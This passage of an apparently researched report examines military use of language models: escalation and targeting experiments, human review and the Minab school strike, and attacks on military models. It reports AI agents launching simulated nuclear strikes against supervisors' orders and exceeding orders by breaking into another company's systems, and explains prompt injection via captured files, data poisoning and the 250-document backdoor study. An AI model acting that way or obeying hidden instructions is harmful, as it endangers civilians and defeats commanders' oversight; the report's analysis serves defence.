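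This rate is far below Payne's 95 percent, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts games rather than individual choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 48 percent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as rules that reward force and opponents who respond to each other's attacks. Outside the laboratory, a headquarters that consults a model every hour likewise gives it many more chances to make an extreme recommendation than one that consults it once.

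The models often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer all five times, and how often its five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
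| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

For roughly one prompt in four, two officers who asked the same model the same question might get different answers, one recommending a threat of nuclear war and the other leaving nuclear weapons out. Neither officer would know about the other's answer. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained, however. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

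The models' recommendations varied widely with the country they advised. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some of the models' answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But staff who use a model to play the enemy in an exercise should know that the enemy's name alone can make that country look more dangerous.

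Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Restraint in a crisis did not always extend to arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 percent of the time. Some of these refusals came from the answer format, which allowed only yes or no. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

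### Civilian targets

Choosing targets is closer than waging nuclear war to what armed forces already use models for. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 direct military operations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. It measured how often each model struck civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and scored every strike for the harm it would do to civilians.

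All three models chose civilian targets. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times, so using Llama instead of Gemini would have meant almost four times as many unlawful strikes. The average harm score also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which a short test with one question per model would miss.

The models chose from a list of actions that included civilian targets. A real headquarters has a list of places that nobody may strike, and software could remove these from a model's options. This would stop the most obvious violations, but it would do less about the rising tolerance for harm, which also arises in attacks on lawful targets with civilians nearby.

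The nationality of the victims may matter as well as the location of the war. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal blog post from November, tested this. A model leads an invented country whose enemy is about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The model can prevent this only by destroying a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the people in the district were American, 3 when they were Israeli, 13 when French, 26 when Russian, and 27 when Chinese or Iranian.

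The gap between 0 and 27 out of 32 is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from a single scenario and may depend on the wording. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5. All three models come from the same company and generation, so even a careful test of one model may be a poor guide to how closely related models behave.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

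Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is overstated. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, and tested changes that any staff officer could make. One lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The others each added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. They ran each version ten times.

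| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than giving it facts about escalation. The instruction reduced violent actions by more than 80 percent and nuclear actions from about six across ten games to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, and that more capable models should respond even better.

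The results are good evidence that instructions matter, but they don't support such a broad conclusion. Ten games are too few to rule out nuclear use, since a model that used nuclear weapons in one game out of five on average would still avoid them in all ten games about 11 percent of the time. All eight nations also received the same calming instruction, but a real adversary would not cooperate in this way. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took its territory.

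Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the score does not measure whether a nation achieved its goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would score very well. A useful adviser has to avoid needless escalation without inviting an attack, but the experiment measured only escalation.

Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most probable answer, whether or not that answer is wise. An officer who asks the same question five times and gets the same reply may take this as a sign of certainty, when the low temperature has only hidden the model's other likely answers.

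If a few dozen words can cut escalation by more than half, other words can presumably increase it, as League and Dawson's instruction to Red did. Wording can also have effects that nobody intended. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Shrivastava and others in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed models' decisions. They also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. So whoever writes the standing instructions for a military model has considerable influence over its advice, and a commander who reads only the advice will not see those instructions.

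### Playing a president and advising one

A model assigned the role of a reckless leader may act recklessly only because the role calls for it. Payne's instructions described the leader of one state as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. In that role, Gemini's output described its "intuitive and dramatic style" as a tool for unpredictability, nearly quoting the instructions. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This is good reason to think that the models differ, but it does not show that any of them would behave the same way outside a fictional scenario.

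Researchers could get closer to an answer by disguising the test as ordinary staff work. They could give a model a folder of realistic reports and ask for a planning memo, without mentioning a game or a president. None of the experiments above did this. It would not settle the matter, because a model might still recognise the exercise from its details, but it would resemble how armed forces use these tools.

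It is also hard to say what counts as too aggressive without human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues left out a human group because experts disagree so strongly that the study would have needed a wide range of them. Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders faced real deaths and were not competing for scored territory. League and Dawson note that war games also push human players towards action. Nobody can say whether recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 or 23 percent of answers is unusual until experts answer the same 76 escalation scenarios.

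A model advising a commander, unlike one acting as commander, influences decisions through which options it lists, how it ranks them and what it leaves out. The benchmark is closer to this role than Payne's game because models make recommendations in it. Its results suggest that an adviser is more likely to regularly propose nuclear threats than to suddenly call for a nuclear strike. A commander can reject these proposals, but may start to see nuclear threats as a normal choice if they appear in every third planning memo.

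Models can also influence plans indirectly, through war games officers use to test ideas. If a model plays the enemy and decides the results, officers may treat its tendencies as lessons and build them into a war plan. Matlin argues that no such game should inform planning or policy without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that purpose. Without one, Matlin would use open-ended war games only to look for faults in the models. This limit seems sensible, given how much one instruction changed League and Dawson's results.

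### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Some findings have held across several generations of models. In 2024, Rivera's team could not predict when a model would escalate. In 2026, models still gave five identical answers to fewer than half of the escalation prompts. Models from different developers still behave differently, and the way a question is framed still changes the answers. Better reasoning does not seem to solve the problem by itself. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and others in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. The experiment tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

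Models do not always escalate. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers to the benchmark's crisis scenarios, and two instances of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns in Payne's game without going beyond nuclear signalling. How often models use nuclear weapons appears to depend more on the experiment's design than on the model's age.

The effect of the country also differs between studies. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier study by Jensen and others in which models acted most aggressively as the United States or Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, however, models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States. The earlier study covered foreign policy more broadly, so both results may be correct, but neither supports a general rule about which countries models treat as aggressive.

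The newest OpenAI and Google models in these experiments are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both companies have since released successors. A defence ministry that wants to know how its own system will behave has to test that system with the instructions, documents and tools its staff will use. It should ask each question many times and show officers the full range of answers. If a model recommends a blockade in seven runs and a nuclear threat in three, a planner who reads only one confident answer won't know that the recommendation varies.

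## Whether human review catches the errors

Nearly every proposal to give language models military work relies on a person to approve the result. A false report or reckless recommendation does much less harm if that person catches it. Whether they do depends on how much they trust the machine, how much time they have and what other evidence they look at. Experiments have mostly measured trust, but time and evidence mattered more than trust in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

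### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by attacking a lorry because software labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's correct advice.

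Human reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little, and both errors have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and three people died. The crews' normal practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

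Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, published in a journal in 2024, involved 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

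People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Moderate knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer to a machine. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to accept help.

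Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time, and the earlier participants did so 9.0 percent of the time.

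These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates that it changed cadets' minds about 8 percent of the time and the public's about 18 percent of the time. These estimates are more useful to a commander because they cover only bad advice.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, almost the same share as the public. This probably overstates their distrust, because the 516 rounds counted seem to include some in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. That total is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

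The results are encouraging, but they come from conditions much easier than those in a wartime headquarters. The cadets completed a survey of about 12 minutes for a small amount of course credit. The advice was a simple label, friend or enemy. A language model can give a fluent paragraph of reasons for a wrong conclusion, and neither experiment tested how people respond to advice of that kind.

The AI in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, while a tool an army would buy should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore check an accurate tool less carefully than participants checked the one in the experiments. The design could measure only errors of commission, because participants always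 received advice before they could correct an answer.

### Twelve minutes for each target

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers work ten-hour shifts, which gives them 12 minutes for each target. If 2 percent of the proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch four in five of those, they stop 16 wrong targets a day and approve four, or 120 over 30 days.

All the figures in this example and in the table below are illustrative. No armed force has published its own.

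| Proposals a day | Share wrong | Minutes for each | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Wrong targets approved each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 12 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 6 | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 6 | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 12 | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 12 | 2 | 50% | 1 |

If reviewers keep catching the same share of errors, doubling the number of proposals doubles the number of wrong approvals. If having less time for each proposal also lowers that share from 80 to 60 percent, the number of wrong approvals quadruples.

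A more accurate model helps a great deal. At an error rate of 2 percent, a reviewer who checks 50 proposals a day sees one wrong proposal a day. At 0.2 percent, the reviewer sees one every ten days and may well stop looking hard. But even if the reviewers then catch only half the errors, together they approve one wrong target a day, compared with four at the higher error rate.

A reviewer with twelve minutes has time to look at a recent satellite image or search for the name of a place, but not to send a drone. Using that time to reread the model's summary of an outdated record is of little use.

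### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The counts of the dead differ:

- Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.
- US senators cited reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in all, in a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).
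- A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American target records still listed the school as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

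The compound was probably on a target list that US Central Command had built up over decades, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. The main US target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Several checks could have revealed the school.

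| Check | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's note from 2019 | An analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a tool with no link to the main target database | The Decoder |
| Alerts in the software for developing targets | The alerts called for fresh checks of old data, but commanders set them aside to move quickly | Aydogan, relaying CNN |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target | It is unclear whether anyone began it | The Decoder |
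| Software that compares old and new satellite images | Reviewers who saw an anomaly would normally request it, but it is unclear whether anyone did | Albergotti |
| Review by specialists in preventing civilian harm | Nobody from the team looked at the site | Los Angeles Times |
| The Maven Smart System | Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent information | Los Angeles Times |

Officers had looked at the building several times, but nobody had updated the database. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old Defense Intelligence Agency data with newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. But analysts had reportedly updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites like this one had to wait. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable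 that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. The team's reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about this site.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the mistake on the people who gathered the intelligence and studied the satellite photographs. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made it, because AI can take in far more information and even an internet search could have found the school.

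A November test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, casts some doubt on that. Vals gave models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 that showed the site's dividing wall, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's best models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

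The test shows that a model reviewing newer pictures alone might not have saved the school. The models worked from pictures, so the test does not refute the point about an internet search. They were also asked for targets, sometimes exactly three, which encouraged them to mark something. A fairer test of review would give the model the old target record, recent images and a search engine, and ask whether the record was still correct.

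Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave more weight to time pressure, telling Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to settle the targets. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Staff seem to have spent little of the time saved on checking this site.

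Human error and pace are compatible explanations, since people left an old classification in the database and, in a hurried process, no one corrected it before the attack. The officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, although it is unclear why they expected it to catch outdated information. If they checked less because Maven gave no warning, that was an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

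Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. This is dangerous because nobody checks the age of the data if officers think the software does it and the supplier thinks the officers do.

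No public evidence establishes that a language model contributed to the choice of the school. The AI that some staff relied on may have been Maven's image recognition or ranking software. Accounts of Claude's work conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer says Claude does not directly create targets. Neither account describes what, if anything, Claude did with the file on Minab. Central Command declined to comment when the Washington Post asked whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

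The official findings are incomplete. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible. Two days later, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it or publicly accepted responsibility.

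In its own report that month, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both conclusions concern the duty to check a target, which applies whether or not software proposed it.

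### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Critics of human review often cite Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants. In an April 2024 report by the Israeli magazine +972, Israeli intelligence officers said that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before approving an attack. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

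Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, giving each analyst more time would not have solved the problem, because an analyst can follow every rule and still approve the wrong person when commanders accept a high chance of misidentification.

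Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long the officers took and what they looked at. Lavender is not known to be a language model, so the case is evidence about how armies review a machine's suggestions, but not about how accurate a language model's suggestions would be.

### Remedies for weak review

Training has the most direct experimental support, but the evidence is limited. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and AI background. But West Point selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. They could test this by training a randomly chosen half of a class before the experiment.

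Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate AI background were more likely than beginners to change their answers after AI advice. If the same is true of officers, a short course on a new tool could make them trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Practice on cases in which the tool is wrong would probably help more than a lecture on how it works.

Reviewers also need to know how far to trust a particular tool. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Relying on that description is sensible if it is true, but if an army called a poorly tested tool "validated", the same habit would lead reviewers into errors.

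Showing sources is reasonable, but its value depends on how the screen presents them. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs make people engage with the machine's output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A confidently worded paragraph from a language model on why a building is a headquarters may do more harm than good. The date of the latest image, a link to it and any analyst's objection would be more useful.

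In Minab, however, the software reportedly warned that the data was old, and commanders dismissed the warnings. A stronger safeguard would block a target until somebody verified the data or a named commander accepted the risk in writing. Nobody has published a test of such a rule, and commanders might come to sign the waivers as quickly as they now dismiss alerts. The rule would at least force somebody to decide whether to rely on the old data.

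A second reviewer, like the second check on the flagged ships, must not repeat the first one's mistakes. In the illustrative example, an independent check that caught four in five of the remaining errors would cut wrong approvals from four a day to 0.8. With the same 20 people, though, each check would get six minutes instead of 12. If both reviewers read the same outdated record, all four wrong targets could still be approved.

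Real cases fit this. Several reviews of the Minab site did not correct the database, but officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by checking where the intelligence report had come from. The best second reviewer is probably someone who asks a different question, such as who uses the building now, and is allowed to look outside the target file. Central Command's civilian-harm team had roughly that job before the cuts.

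Software could do part of this work. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for missed anomalies or false alarms. The function could save lives, but it could also encourage the belief that Maven checks everything, which some staff held even before the function was added.

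The officials' account of Minab and simple arithmetic support limits on pace, but there is little experimental evidence for them. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from time pressure.

A rule requiring at least 12 minutes of review per target would limit 20 reviewers to 1,000 targets a day, and a commander who wanted to strike more would need more reviewers. The delay matters more for a mobile launcher, which may drive away during the check, than for a building. Commanders planning the attack on Iran wanted to paralyse its forces before they could respond, which made even buildings seem urgent on the first day. But the Minab site had been in American records for years, and staff could have checked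 it long before anybody set a date for the war.

Records of who checked what are useful for finding out which checks work, but they would not stop a tired officer from approving a bad target, and there is no direct evidence that they reduce errors. A July 2026 letter released by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asks the Pentagon what procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what review must follow. The 2019 note shows why the second question matters, since an analyst wrote down the changes but the record had no effect.

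Armed forces also need to study the errors they discover. Egypt Independent reported that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the final phase of its damage assessment of the strike, which the agency almost always carries out.

A useful record would list the documents and images each reviewer opened, their dates, the time spent, any objection and who overruled it. In exercises, staff could add known errors to the queue, such as a building listed as a barracks that is now a clinic, and count how many the reviewers catch. This would replace the invented figure of four in five with a measured one, and show whether it falls in the ninth hour of a shift or when the number of proposals doubles.

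## How a military model can be misled, corrupted or exceed its orders

As far as anyone knows, no enemy contributed to the false report about the Chinese ship or the outdated record of the school in Minab. In a longer war, an enemy would try to cause such errors, either by writing misleading material for a model to read or by tampering with the model before an army installs it. An agent can also exceed its orders without any enemy involvement, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems.

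### Instructions hidden in enemy documents

Prompt injection is text hidden in material that a model reads, which the model treats as an instruction. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 400 files captured at a depot. One file contains a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to describe the depot as a dairy. The model may follow that line without the analyst ever seeing it.

A well-built database program receives its commands and its data separately, so a customer's name cannot become a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, including the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the captured files. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to obey the instructions but only analyse the files. Nothing in the basic procedure enforces this learned tendency, so a sentence in a file that looks enough like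 an order can still change what the model writes next.

A company can reduce the danger by keeping its email assistant away from strangers' messages, but an intelligence agency has to read what strangers and enemies write. The AI Now Institute warns that adversaries could hijack language models in this way and influence military decisions.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, held a public competition with British and American government institutes and several AI developers to see how well such attacks work. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The attackers had to redirect the agent without the user noticing. For an army, the concealment is more worrying than the redirection, because an officer who receives a normal-looking summary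 has no reason to open the original file. The competition's research paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), attributes the vulnerability to agents' use of outside material such as emails, documents and code.

### How often the attacks succeed

Developers now publish how often such attacks succeed on a benchmark built by Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures from July, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's from September. The last column shows how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

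| Model | Who published the figure | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, so the two companies' tests probably differed in their attacks or settings. A direct comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 8.5 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent is therefore unreliable. Within each company's figures, the newer model is clearly better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

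OpenAI's internal test results are even better, with GPT-6 Astra resisting 99.79 percent of indirect attacks. But an automated attacker generated those tests, and OpenAI uses the same approach to train the model's resistance. The outside benchmark is probably a better guide to how the model would handle new kinds of attack from an enemy.

Even a 0.2 percent success rate matters if the enemy can try often. If it planted hidden instructions in 1,000 documents that an agent will read, and each had an independent 0.2 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since 1,000 copies of an instruction that fails once will probably all fail. A capable enemy would therefore test its instructions first. It could attack a downloaded open-weight model in private for months, or practise on the commercial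 version of a closed model, which may closely resemble the military version.

A model's vulnerability to attack can depend more on the setting in which it is used than on the model itself. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would, the attackers' success rate reached 57.1 percent by the 200th attempt, even with extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. A military model that reads captured files or intercepted messages is taking in outside content of this kind.

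Safeguards around a model make attacks much less likely to succeed. A later VentureBeat article reported that when Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a browsing agent, attacks succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without added safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. A defence ministry that installs a model on an isolated network should check whether those safeguards came with the model.

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios. This is an excellent result, but it is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

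No model resists every attack, so the best defence is to limit what a successful attack can do. An agent that reads captured files should not also be able to send messages, change the target list or request a strike. A separate program that never sees the files can pass on the agent's findings in a fixed form, such as a place, a date and a document number. These limits work well against unwanted actions but much less well against a misleading summary, because the summary is what the analyst asked for. At the second degree of access, intelligence analysis, somebody still has to read the original passages behind any claim that might lead to a military attack.

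### False records without any instruction

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated material in the data a model learns from or uses to answer questions. It lets an enemy mislead the model without giving it instructions. An enemy that wants to protect a missile launcher could fill local transport records with false timber deliveries to the valley where it is hidden. One that wants to embarrass its opponent could forge documents that place a headquarters in a building full of refugees. A model that resisted every prompt injection would still repeat these records, and a careful analyst might too.

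Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that the growing use of AI for military decisions makes the data behind those decisions an attractive target in war. Decision-support systems become more useful as they take in more sources, so armed forces have reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public data. Each new source also gives the enemy another place to plant false data, and AI makes forged images and documents easier to produce. An attack meant only to confuse a targeting system may also kill civilians or escalate the conflict.

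Armies used decoys and forged papers long before AI, and their opponents learned to expect them. Software that combines many sources, as Maven does, may make such deception more effective. A forged shipping entry, a news article based on it and a social media post about the article can look like three independent sources. A model may well generate a report that "multiple sources" place the headquarters in the building.

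The usual defence is provenance, which means recording where each item came from, who could have changed it and which other items depend on it. A drone's camera can attach a digital signature to its video so that software can later confirm that nobody has altered the file. Staff can also require two sources with separate origins before they propose a target. These checks are good at catching tampering with an army's own data. But a signature can't reveal that the launcher in an authentic video is made of plywood, and an army can't sign a public record on behalf of the unknown foreign clerk who wrote it. An enemy can also deceive two sources with separate origins by forging records of a launcher and parking a plywood one at the recorded location.

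### 250 documents

An attacker can also corrupt a model during training. The attacker usually aims to plant a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests.

Earlier research assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, often 0.1 percent. That would make large models hard to poison, because they learn from so much text. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into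 the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted to see whether the trigger phrase would later make a model produce gibberish.

250 documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of the tokens, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

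The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to particular work. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still did well on ordinary tests, and phrases that resembled the trigger rarely made it comply with harmful requests.

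The fine-tuning result may be more relevant to armed forces than the pretraining result, because a defence ministry is unlikely to train a large model from scratch but might well fine-tune one on its own reports. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have done much less work on how practical this would be than on attacks through the public web.

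The study does not show that anyone can take over a leading model with 250 web pages. Its largest model was small by current standards. The two behaviours it tested in pretraining, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, are also much simpler than omitting one country's launchers from an agent's reports. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. The study's firm conclusion, which is narrower but still uncomfortable, is that size alone does not protect a model from poisoning.

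Even the backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish could do harm in war. If an enemy put the trigger into its radio messages, the model that summarises those messages could become useless on the first night of an offensive. Staff would at least notice the gibberish, but they would have much more trouble noticing fluent summaries that left something out.

### Tampered models on isolated networks

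An open-weight model exposes an army to a simpler attack, because an enemy can retrain it with a backdoor and publish the altered copy under a similar name. If the army installs that copy, isolating its network doesn't remove the danger, because the backdoor is already inside the model and staff can load the trigger themselves in an intercepted message.

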